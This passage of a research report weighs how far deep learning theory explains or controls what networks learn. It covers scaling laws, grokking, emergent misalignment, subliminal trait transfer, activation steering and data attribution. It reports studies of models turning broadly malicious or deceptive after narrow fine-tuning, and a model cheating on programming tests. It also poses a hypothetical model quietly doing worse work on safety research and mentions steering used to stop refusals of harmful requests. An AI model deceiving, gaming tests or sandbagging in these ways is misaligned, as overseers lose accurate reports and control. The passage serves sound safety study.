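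However, the network's internal features don't change in this limit. Its hidden units respond to a picture of a dog after training as they did before, so the network has to build its answer from the random features it started with. The best-understood kind of nonlinear network therefore doesn't learn concepts, and concept learning is what the safety case is about. Simon and colleagues add that the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

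The same finite network can learn with large changes to its weights or with very small ones, depending on how its output is scaled. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. When it was multiplied by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Simon and colleagues compare this to a material that springs back after a light push but changes its internal structure after a hard one.

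A different scaling, the basis of muP, lets features change even at infinite width, but theorists can solve the resulting equations only in special cases. The fixed-feature theory might still apply to alignment, because some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model changes it in a nearly linear way. Nearly linear change would fit the suspicion that safety training is shallow, though it wouldn't prove it.

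### Scaling laws and their rival explanations

Engineers used scaling laws to plan GPT-4 without knowing why the loss falls as a power law in data, model size or compute. Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of these laws in realistic settings.

One recent attempt came close on small models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how fast the loss falls with more training data, in five steps:

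1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β).
2. With *P* training tokens, random noise in the measured links shrinks as *P*^(−1/2).
3. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance that grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).
4. The part of the uncertainty about the next token that more context can remove shrinks as *n*^(−γ).
5. The removable part of the loss therefore falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

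For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is therefore 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, which means that ten times as much data should cut the removable loss by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, which implies a cut of 28%. Small transformers trained on the two collections matched both predictions within the margins of error.

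This is a serious test because the exponents had no free parameters to adjust. But nobody can count every possible long context, so Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ with language models they had already trained. The usable context was also only a few tens of tokens, whereas companies train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a very different explanation. They argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and as the predictions become more certain, the gradients shrink in a way that makes part of the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3. Their full formula is:

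loss = *A*/time^(1/3) + *B*/width + *C*/depth + floor

Ten times as much training would then cut the first term by 54%, whatever text the model trains on. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models from the open Pythia family. They suggest that both accounts may hold, with the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later. They call their own account a hypothesis that needs more testing.

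Other results complicate both explanations. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), trained transformers on random walks through networks of points and got scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws. Ramani and Jain, in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), found that the optimiser can change the scaling law's exponent too. In a simplified regression model, doubling the size lowered the loss by about 8% with gradient descent and 19% with a more elaborate optimiser. They leave open whether this holds for large language models.

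Researchers have used scaling laws to predict losses in advance. Explanations of why the laws hold have mostly come years later, and they differ on whether better data could change the exponent.

### Two surprises that theorists explained afterwards

The one-weight network at the start of this report had the loss (2*w* − 6)², whose curvature is 8. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the answer by 1 − learning rate × curvature. With a learning rate of 0.05 the factor is 0.6, so the distance shrinks. With 0.3 it is −1.4, so the weight overshoots by more each time. Gradient descent diverges on this loss when the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate.

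Textbook theory suggests staying below that boundary. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that ordinary networks don't stay below it when each training step uses all the data. The largest curvature rose until it reached 2 divided by the learning rate, then hovered there while the loss kept falling over the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

An explanation followed in 2022. Once the curvature passes the boundary, the weights start to oscillate, and in a real network the oscillation pushes them towards a flatter region, where it dies down. By 2025, theorists could describe the average path of the weights with equations that matched experiments closely. They still can't explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks, or fully extend the theory to the optimisers that companies use. The classical formula gave the exact boundary, but people did not predict from it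 that training would settle there.

Grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later, was also a surprise. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic. A typical task was addition on a clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3. The networks could suddenly improve on new examples long after they had fit all their training examples.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others analysed a small transformer trained to add numbers on a clock numbered 0 to 112. It learned to treat the numbers as angles and add them by rotation. This general method formed gradually while the model still did poorly on new examples. A penalty on large weights then removed the answers it had memorised from the training data, and its performance on new examples jumped.

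Someone who knew about the rotation method could have watched it form and predicted the jump. But the researchers worked out what to measure only after they had analyzed the trained network. Nobody could do that analysis for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

### From two concepts to a current model

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how far exact solutions have come since 2013. They studied when a concept gets one consistent direction inside a network. Their model has only two concepts, shape and colour, with two values each. They measured the alignment between the direction from "circle" to "square" among red objects and the corresponding direction among blue ones, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

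In a linear network, the final alignment depends on a ratio *r*. This compares how strongly the data tie shape to colour with how strongly they show shape by itself:

alignment = (1 − √(*r* for inputs × *r* for targets)) / (1 + √(*r* for inputs × *r* for targets))

If both ratios are 0.25, the alignment is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. In a network trained on images of simple objects, alignment levelled off well below the perfect alignment that earlier theories predicted.

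They also proved that two common nonlinear steps weaken the alignment, and found evidence of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. So a model with two concepts correctly predicted the direction of one effect in a current language model, though not which concepts Gemma would learn.

Simon and colleagues hope that such results will carry over because networks often turn out alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Better language models also seem to represent things more like image models do, although this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. But the 100 copies of BERT show that networks can look alike on most measures and still differ on the behaviour that matters.

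### Which design choices theory settles

Theory has been most useful for adjusting a setting when something else changes, as muP does for the learning rate when a network gets wider. Engineers still have to find the first value by experiment, and Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully explain why muP works so well at the widths people use. Other choices are in a similar state:

| Choice | What theory gives | What engineers still have to find |
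|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for a larger batch of examples | Multiply it by 4 for a batch 4 times as large, or by 2 with adaptive optimisers such as Adam | The rate for the original batch |
| Batch size | A trade-off between fewer steps and less total computation | Where the trade-off lies for the task |
| Scaling for more layers | Two candidate rules | Which rule is better |
| Mixture of training data | Formulas that predict the loss from the mixture | The constants, from small training runs |
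| Optimiser | Ideas that inspired some designs | Which one works best |

Liu and Gore's formula also gives the best ratio of a network's width to its number of layers. For DeepMind's Chinchilla family, they calculate that this ratio is about 64, but that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of its removable part. Engineers had already come close to the best ratio by experiment.

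An engineer can't use anything in the table to predict which concepts a network will learn. The formulas for the data mixture come closest, but they predict the loss on each kind of text, not what the model does with that text. Theory helps even less with choosing what to reward.

### What remains unexplained

Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey theories of large language models and find them scattered across separate topics. They list several phenomena that are hard to bring under a single theory:

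- **In-context learning:** a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.
- **Hallucination:** a model states false things as if they were facts.
- **"Aha moments":** during training, a model's way of solving problems changes suddenly.

Classical theory also assumes that training examples are independent and come from a single source, which isn't true of text from the web. The open questions Gan and colleagues list include the limits of training a model on its own output and the limits of mathematical guarantees of safety. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand could widen as models grow, because larger models may develop forms of reasoning that nobody can trace.

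Simon and colleagues set out ten open problems that cover much of the gap between theory and practice. Four are about what networks learn: what structure natural data have, whether training favours simple functions, how to define a feature, and in what sense different models learn the same things. Three are more mathematical: finding a solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear, determining whether real networks approximate infinite ones, and relating curvature to what a network learns. The other three are predicting scaling exponents, eliminating hyperparameters, and explaining why some optimisers work better than others.

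Reinforcement learning hardly appears on their list, mentioned only as something a future solvable model might apply to. Yet it is the kind of training that worries safety researchers most. Developers use it to shape how a model pursues goals, and Apollo's researchers expect scheming to arise during it. It is also harder to analyse. The theory of deep linear networks assumes fixed correlations in the data, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers become its training data, so both the text and its correlations change as the model learns.

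### Whether decades of work have failed

Able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one, and a sceptic could conclude that none exists. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, so earlier theorists had much less to observe. They also point out that many more people now work on the problem and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.

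The first of these points is convincing. For much of the field's history, theorists asked what a network could represent or when a simple model would generalise, and they made progress on both. For example, the universal approximation theorem of 1989 showed that neural networks can represent any continuous function. Gan and colleagues note that this was about 33 years before ChatGPT, so in that case theory was ahead. But the theorem doesn't show how to train such a network or what it will learn, and researchers could hardly study those questions in large language models before the models existed. The growth of the field is weaker evidence, because a field can grow even if its problem can't be solved.

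Theory may lag partly because demand for it is weak. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that scaling has reduced the need for explanations. Better performance used to require better algorithms, which took understanding, but now more data and computing power are often enough.

Specialists have disagreed about the prospects. Around the start of 2020, Michael Elad, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, told the Simons Foundation that the field was facing "a giant, dark monster". Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, was "very pleasantly surprised" by how much the theory had improved in two years. Some of the progress at the time, including Arora's own work, concerned infinitely wide networks, and in some of these the features never change during training. The advances were real, but they did not necessarily explain how networks learn concepts.

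### Years, distance and design choices

Particular phenomena have usually taken a few years to explain. The table also includes neural collapse, in which a classifier's final layer ends up grouping examples into tight, evenly spaced clusters, one for each class.

| Phenomenon | Reported | Explained | Where the explanation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting random labels while generalising from real ones | 2016 | About 2020 | Networks with fixed features |
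| Scaling laws | 2017 | Still disputed in 2026 | Small models, or under particular assumptions |
| Double descent | 2019 | 2019–2020 | Linearised models |
| Neural collapse | 2020 | 2021 | Classifiers, with a small penalty on large weights |
| Edge of stability | 2021 | 2022, in part | Training on all the data at every step |
| Grokking | 2022 | 2023 | Small arithmetic tasks |

"Decades" is therefore the wrong word for these delays. It would be fairer for the general question of why networks learn what they do, which is much older and still unanswered. The table also makes theory look somewhat better than it is, because it contains phenomena that theorists chose to work on, and most of the explanations cover only a simplified case.

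The gap between solved models and models in use is much greater, and nobody can sensibly express it in years. Exact solutions cover four items or two concepts, while a language model learns from trillions of tokens. Some predictions still hold at that scale, as the one about Gemma 4 did. But nobody knows how to predict from a training set of realistic size which concepts a network will form.

Theory has settled a few design questions about scale and has already saved companies money, but it has settled almost none of the choices that determine a model's concepts or goals. For a funder who cares about safety, this is the most important part of the lag, and faster progress on learning rates would not reduce it.

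## Whether knowing how concepts are learned has improved control

The safety case depends on the claim that understanding how networks learn will help people control what they learn. Barez and colleagues similarly ask whether interpretability, the study of how models work, makes models any safer. Experiments since 2022 give a partial answer. Their weight as evidence depends on whether a theory came before the result or only explained it later, whether a simpler method did as well, and whether the result held on large models.

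### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and the others called emergent misalignment. According to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, so they weren't aware that any theory of learning implied it. Turner and Soligo's team later produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

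OpenAI researchers then looked for an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Some of this reasoning mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

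Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added each direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The direction with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

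The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a bad character makes bad answers more likely, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens that character, including its other habits.

This explanation led to a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their ordinary tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona was noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive.

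The result counts in favour of sparse autoencoders, which did worse than simple probes in DeepMind's comparison. But Wang and colleagues found the direction by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, using questions that brought out the misbehaviour. They don't know how well the method would find kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for.

A developer who had noticed the misalignment could have tried the simplest remedy, further training on good examples, without knowing anything about personas. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

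In an experiment on another model, steering controlled honesty quite well but removed at most about half of the wider misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data, which raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced that share to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, well above the original score.

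Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Advocates of theory want this kind of forecast, although this one came from fitting a predictor to data. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, hoping to produce a model that learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

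AISI complains that most explanations of failures in unfamiliar situations are after-the-fact stories, such as that a model "latched onto a brittle shortcut". The persona account is better because researchers can test it by changing activations. But they developed it only after the surprising result, and it doesn't predict how much bad data will make a new model go wrong.

### If a model did worse work on safety research

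Experiments alone might not fully explain a model's behavior. Suppose a model does worse work on safety research than on other research, without disclosing it. A developer who suspected this could give the model programming tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the results. Repeating the comparison on copies saved during training would show when the gap appeared.

Neither test would explain why training produced the gap, so the developer might not know how to prevent it in the next model. But existing theory hardly covers reinforcement learning, so if the gap had grown during that stage, the theory would probably not explain it either.

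### Subliminal learning

Theory has had more success with a strange effect in distillation, the training of a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud and others told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

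Cloud and the others also proved a theorem about it. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, on the inputs used to train the student. Then:

difference between their outputs ≈ *J* × *d*

student's first step ∝ *J*ᵀ × *J* × *d*

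*J*ᵀ is the table *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change *d* is proportional to the sum of the squares of the entries of *J* × *d*. Squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about.

The two-weight network that tells dogs from grass shows the effect. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training on dogs moves the teacher's weights to (3, 0). The student is not trained on dogs, only on the teacher's output of 3 for one unrelated input, (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.05, one step moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0.3). This raises its output for a dog indoors, with inputs (2, 0), from 0 to 0.6, closer to the teacher's 6.

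Cloud and the others found something similar in a network for recognising handwritten digits, an experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes in detail. They gave the network extra outputs that had no meaning, then trained the student only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on artificial images. The student learned to recognise digits even though its training included no real digits, no correct labels and none of the teacher's predictions of which digit an image showed.

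The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't guarantee the student will keep following the teacher once the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but it can reduce the fraction of the change the student recovers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) supports extending the idea to longer training, at least for the network that recognises digits.

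The theorem appeared with the discovery, so it gave no advance warning. But it did suggest avoiding distillation from a teacher that shares the student's starting weights. In the first experiments, traits hardly passed between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further and concluded that traits pass only when the models share starting weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that it isn't. They used two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in starting weights, training data or the order of that data. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

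| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
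| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A different starting point therefore makes transfer much weaker without ruling it out. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer that people misread as a necessary one. A developer who relied on that misreading would have wrongly believed that a different starting point prevented transfer.

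Some of the signal also comes simply from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, so their order carried no information. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on numbers it generates learns a similar shift. To test whether the teacher's direction could predict which preferences would pass to the student, they added it to a copy that had not been trained on the numbers and recorded how often the copy then named the animal. Across 16 animals, with the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5, this rate had a rank correlation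 of 0.752 with the trained students' preference for each animal. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, whose directions had no effect, did not transfer.

That was a successful prediction, but a simpler measure may predict transfer equally well. In experiments with a small Pythia model, Tang and colleagues also found that steering predicted transfer. But once they accounted for how strongly the teacher itself preferred the animal, which is easier to measure, they could no longer detect that steering improved the prediction. They also produced the effect with ordinary gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' claim that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

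Subliminal learning does occur in larger models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment with a student model of 35 billion weights. The teacher had learned a skill in which every answer consists of four whole numbers, and its average error was 1.05. The student trained on the teacher's continuations of lists of words. When the training data included the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, after filtering, the student's average error was 3.73. When the data included only the words the teacher chose, the student's error was 5.88, worse than always guessing the average, but it still learned to answer with four numbers. Researchers therefore found by experiment that hiding the probabilities is a partial defence.

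### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an informed guess at the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed one for how a network chooses its features. They worked with fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For each layer:

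*W*ᵀ*W* ∝ average of *g* *g*ᵀ over the training examples

*W* is the table of the layer's weights, and *g* is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. The left side measures how strongly the layer passes on each direction in its input. The right side, called the average gradient outer product, measures how much the network's output changes when the layer's input moves in that direction. The formula means that a trained layer amplifies the features of its input in proportion to their influence on the network's output.

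Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides of the ansatz. They also proved the ansatz in some special cases, such as when only one layer trains at a time and its weights start at zero.

The ansatz helps explain how a network learns to rely on the wrong concept, like the skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink. If ink tends to appear with cancer in the training data, it has a large effect on the output, so the network amplifies it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right 90.79% of the time. Both sides of the formula indicated that it relied mostly on the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with one person's, accuracy fell by only 3.66%, but when they replaced the eyes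 in the same way, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

This is a good way to catch a shortcut, but it doesn't require the ansatz to be true. Anyone can calculate the right side, which only measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, and replacing the eyes is an ordinary experiment. The ansatz adds a reason for the features that most affect the output to show up in the weights as well.

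Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) later proved a narrower version of the claim in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. Their version applies to the first layer of linear networks, and the right side has to be raised to the power 1/*L* for a network with *L* layers. For example, suppose each layer of a two-layer network multiplies one feature by 2 and another by 1. The output responds to the features with strengths 4 and 1, so the right side is 16 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The left side is 4 and 1, the square roots of those numbers.

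Tansley and colleagues also found nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but don't satisfy the ansatz. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) partly explains why the correlation usually appears during gradient descent. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative to the ansatz, derived from first principles, for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. This alternative applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, so it could cover the layers of a language model. The ansatz is best seen as a useful approximation, and researchers are still finding its limits.

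### From the ansatz to monitoring and steering

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into a learning method called the recursive feature machine. It starts from a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new example by comparing it with the training examples and giving the most similar ones the most influence. Such methods normally can't learn which features matter. The recursive feature machine adds that ability in four steps:

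1. Fit the kernel method, counting every direction in the data equally.
2. Calculate the average gradient outer product, which gives the directions that most affect the predictions.
3. Change the measure of similarity so that those directions count for more.
4. Fit the method again and repeat.

For example, if only the first of two features affects the labels, the model soon stops using the second and treats examples that differ only in that feature as identical.

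Some of the same researchers applied this to language models in *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025). They recorded a model's activations on prompts labelled for a concept such as harmfulness, and fitted a recursive feature machine to each layer. They used the most influential direction in each layer to represent the concept. With as few as 64 labelled prompts, they could monitor the concept by measuring activity along these directions, or steer the model by adding them to its activations.

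Here, work on how networks learn came first, and a tool for control followed. The harder test is whether the tool beats ordinary linear methods, which don't need a theory of how features are learned. The table shows the accuracy of several detectors on four hallucination tests, using Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. On HaluEval-Wild, the detector must identify the type of question likely to cause a hallucination, so chance accuracy is lower than on the other tests.

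| Detector | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
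| GPT-4o, asked to judge the text | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

On every test, the best activation-based detector used the recursive feature machine, sometimes combined with linear regression. But its lead over the best ordinary method was usually small, and the margins of error on the last two tests were about four points or more. On three of the four tests, reading the activations at all mattered far more than the choice of method.

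Small practical decisions have greatly affected how well steering works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and the knowledge of experts. To find a direction, researchers have to choose where in the prompt to read the activations. With the position that Beaglehole and colleagues used, steering worked for 49.3% of the concepts on the 8-billion-weight Llama. It worked for 10.3% of the fears, and reading the activations at a marker two positions earlier raised this to 74.5%.

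Davarmanesh and colleagues chose a position for each layer, taking the one with the most attention to the words that evoked the concept. This raised the overall success rate to 78.2%. Giving more weight to prompts where that attention was stronger raised it to about 95%. The gains also appeared on models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, the improvement came from a practical rule about attention, and choosing positions this way also helped the simpler linear methods.

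Steering works on large models, and theory has contributed to it, though probably less than careful trial and error has. Steering can also make models less safe as well as safer. Davarmanesh and colleagues used it to stop models from refusing harmful requests, and Beaglehole and colleagues used it to get a model to produce valid-looking Social Security numbers in Shakespearean English.

Steering also acts on concepts that a model already has. Davarmanesh and colleagues say it remains unclear why training produces the directions used for steering, or why a few hundred prompts are enough to find them. A developer can use these directions to correct a finished model, but can't yet use this work to decide which concepts the next model will learn.

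### Tracing behaviour back to data

Data attribution tries to find the training examples responsible for something a model does. One method, known as TracIn, follows gradient descent step by step. When the network trains on an example, the loss on some other input changes by roughly:

drop in loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the other input)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If both gradients imply the same changes to the weights, training on the example also improves the model's performance on the other input.

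The two-weight network provides a simple test of the approximation. Its weights start at (0, 0), and it trains on one example with inputs 2 and 2 and the right answer 6. The other example is a dog indoors, with inputs 2 and 0 and a starting loss of 36. The gradients for the two examples are (−24, −24) and (−24, 0), so their dot product is 576. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss on the dog indoors will drop by 5.76, and it actually drops by 5.53. With a learning rate of 0.05, the predicted drop is 28.8 and the actual drop is 23.0. These errors can build up over many large steps, and adding up the effects of trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute.

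In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where the features behind emergent misalignment come from. They studied four open models and again found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Adding single features to previously well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for the sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

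This suggests that a developer could remove or rewrite such stories before training. Researchers might never have formed this hypothesis by watching a model's answers. To show that the stories cause the misalignment, though, someone would have to train models with and without them. A developer willing to pay for that experiment could also have guessed that stories about villains were the cause and tested the guess without attribution. Attribution is most useful when nobody has a good guess, or when full training runs cost too much to test several guesses.

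### Choosing data to shape a network

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying a finished model to an autopsy, because by then it is too late to prevent the problem. It argues that people who watch training could spot the beginnings of unsafe behaviour and intervene. The best-known development to watch for is the formation of induction heads, which continue patterns by copying. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. In a study of 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using its context as these heads formed, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

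That was an observation, and it doesn't explain how to change the outcome. Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, is trying to do so with a quantity called a susceptibility. This measures how much some part of a network would respond to a slight change in its training data, such as a little more legal text:

change in the network's structure ≈ susceptibilities × change in the data

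Researchers can estimate susceptibilities from a single trained network by sampling weight settings close to its own, without training a new network for each mixture of data. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Garrett Baker and others did this for a transformer with 3 million weights. The susceptibilities separated its induction heads from heads that had learned common short phrases.

In *Patterning*, published in 2026, George Wang and Murfet run the formula backwards. They start with the structure they want and calculate the data that should produce it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one more unit of computer code in the data strengthens copying by 2 and bracket-matching by 1, while one more unit of legal text strengthens them by 1 and 3. A developer who wants to strengthen copying by 1 and leave bracket-matching alone has to solve:

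2 × code + 1 × legal = 1

1 × code + 3 × legal = 0

The answer is to add 0.6 units of code and remove 0.2 units of legal text. Someone guessing might have thought to add code, but probably not to remove some legal text to cancel the added code's side effect.

Wang and Murfet used this approach to speed up or delay the formation of the induction mechanism in a small language model. They also trained networks to judge whether brackets balance, a task that several algorithms can do perfectly on the training data. They could choose which algorithm a network learned by changing the weight given to different examples, targeting each solution's local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory.

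Of these results, patterning comes closest to the control described in the safety case. Researchers used the theory to choose an intervention in training, and the intervention changed which of several equally accurate solutions the network learned. But the networks were small and the researchers knew which structures they wanted. In the bracket task, a developer who knew the competing algorithms could instead add training examples on which they disagree. AISI still lists as an open problem whether susceptibilities can be used to find what change in training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour.

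The formula is also reliable only for small changes in the data. The susceptibilities describe a Bayesian learner near one solution, so they might mislead when training jumps to another. Nobody yet knows what "honest" would look like as a target structure in a large model. Researchers could run a more modest test now by giving one team susceptibilities and another the same computing power for trial and error, then comparing how well each team's training data removes a known fault such as emergent misalignment.

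## What steam boilers and other technologies show

Both sides of this debate appeal to the history of technology. LeCun cited telescopes and aeroplanes to show that working devices come before theories. Advocates of theory mostly accept that order, but they also describe how a later theory made something new possible.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that people first built steam engines by tinkering, but that accidents multiplied as builders pushed engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. Governments in Britain and France investigated, and making engines safe came to require thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see the same pattern in internal combustion engines and nuclear reactors, and they expect it in AI because advanced systems may push the world into conditions unlike any in their training.

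Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines helped to inspire thermodynamics, which explains much more than engines. Aeroplanes built by trial and error likewise helped to inspire aerodynamics, which led to better aircraft and a better understanding of how birds fly. Simon and colleagues don't base their safety reasons on these cases. Hanin told Quanta Magazine that engineers could build good trains without thermodynamics but needed it for rockets. That is an argument that theory increases capability, so a funder who fears faster AI progress might count it against theory.

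Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning at MIT, prefers the example of electricity. In Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), a podcast interview, he places AI somewhere between Volta's battery of 1800 and Maxwell's equations of 1864. People built electric motors and generators in those years without really knowing what electricity was. Poggio says the lack of a theory was no obstacle then, and he only hopes that AI will need one. He also mentions the laws that Ohm, Ampère and Faraday discovered in that period, so engineers had partial theories long before Maxwell's general one.

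Of these four arguments, only the one from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is about safety. Steam boilers are a good test of that argument because historians have counted the explosions.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

A typical boiler on a Mississippi steamboat was 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch iron plate, and a boat might carry seven. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, compares the energy of one exploding boiler to that of about 300 pounds of dynamite. Estimates of deaths from American steamboat explosions in the three decades up to 1848 range from 2,221 to about 3,270.

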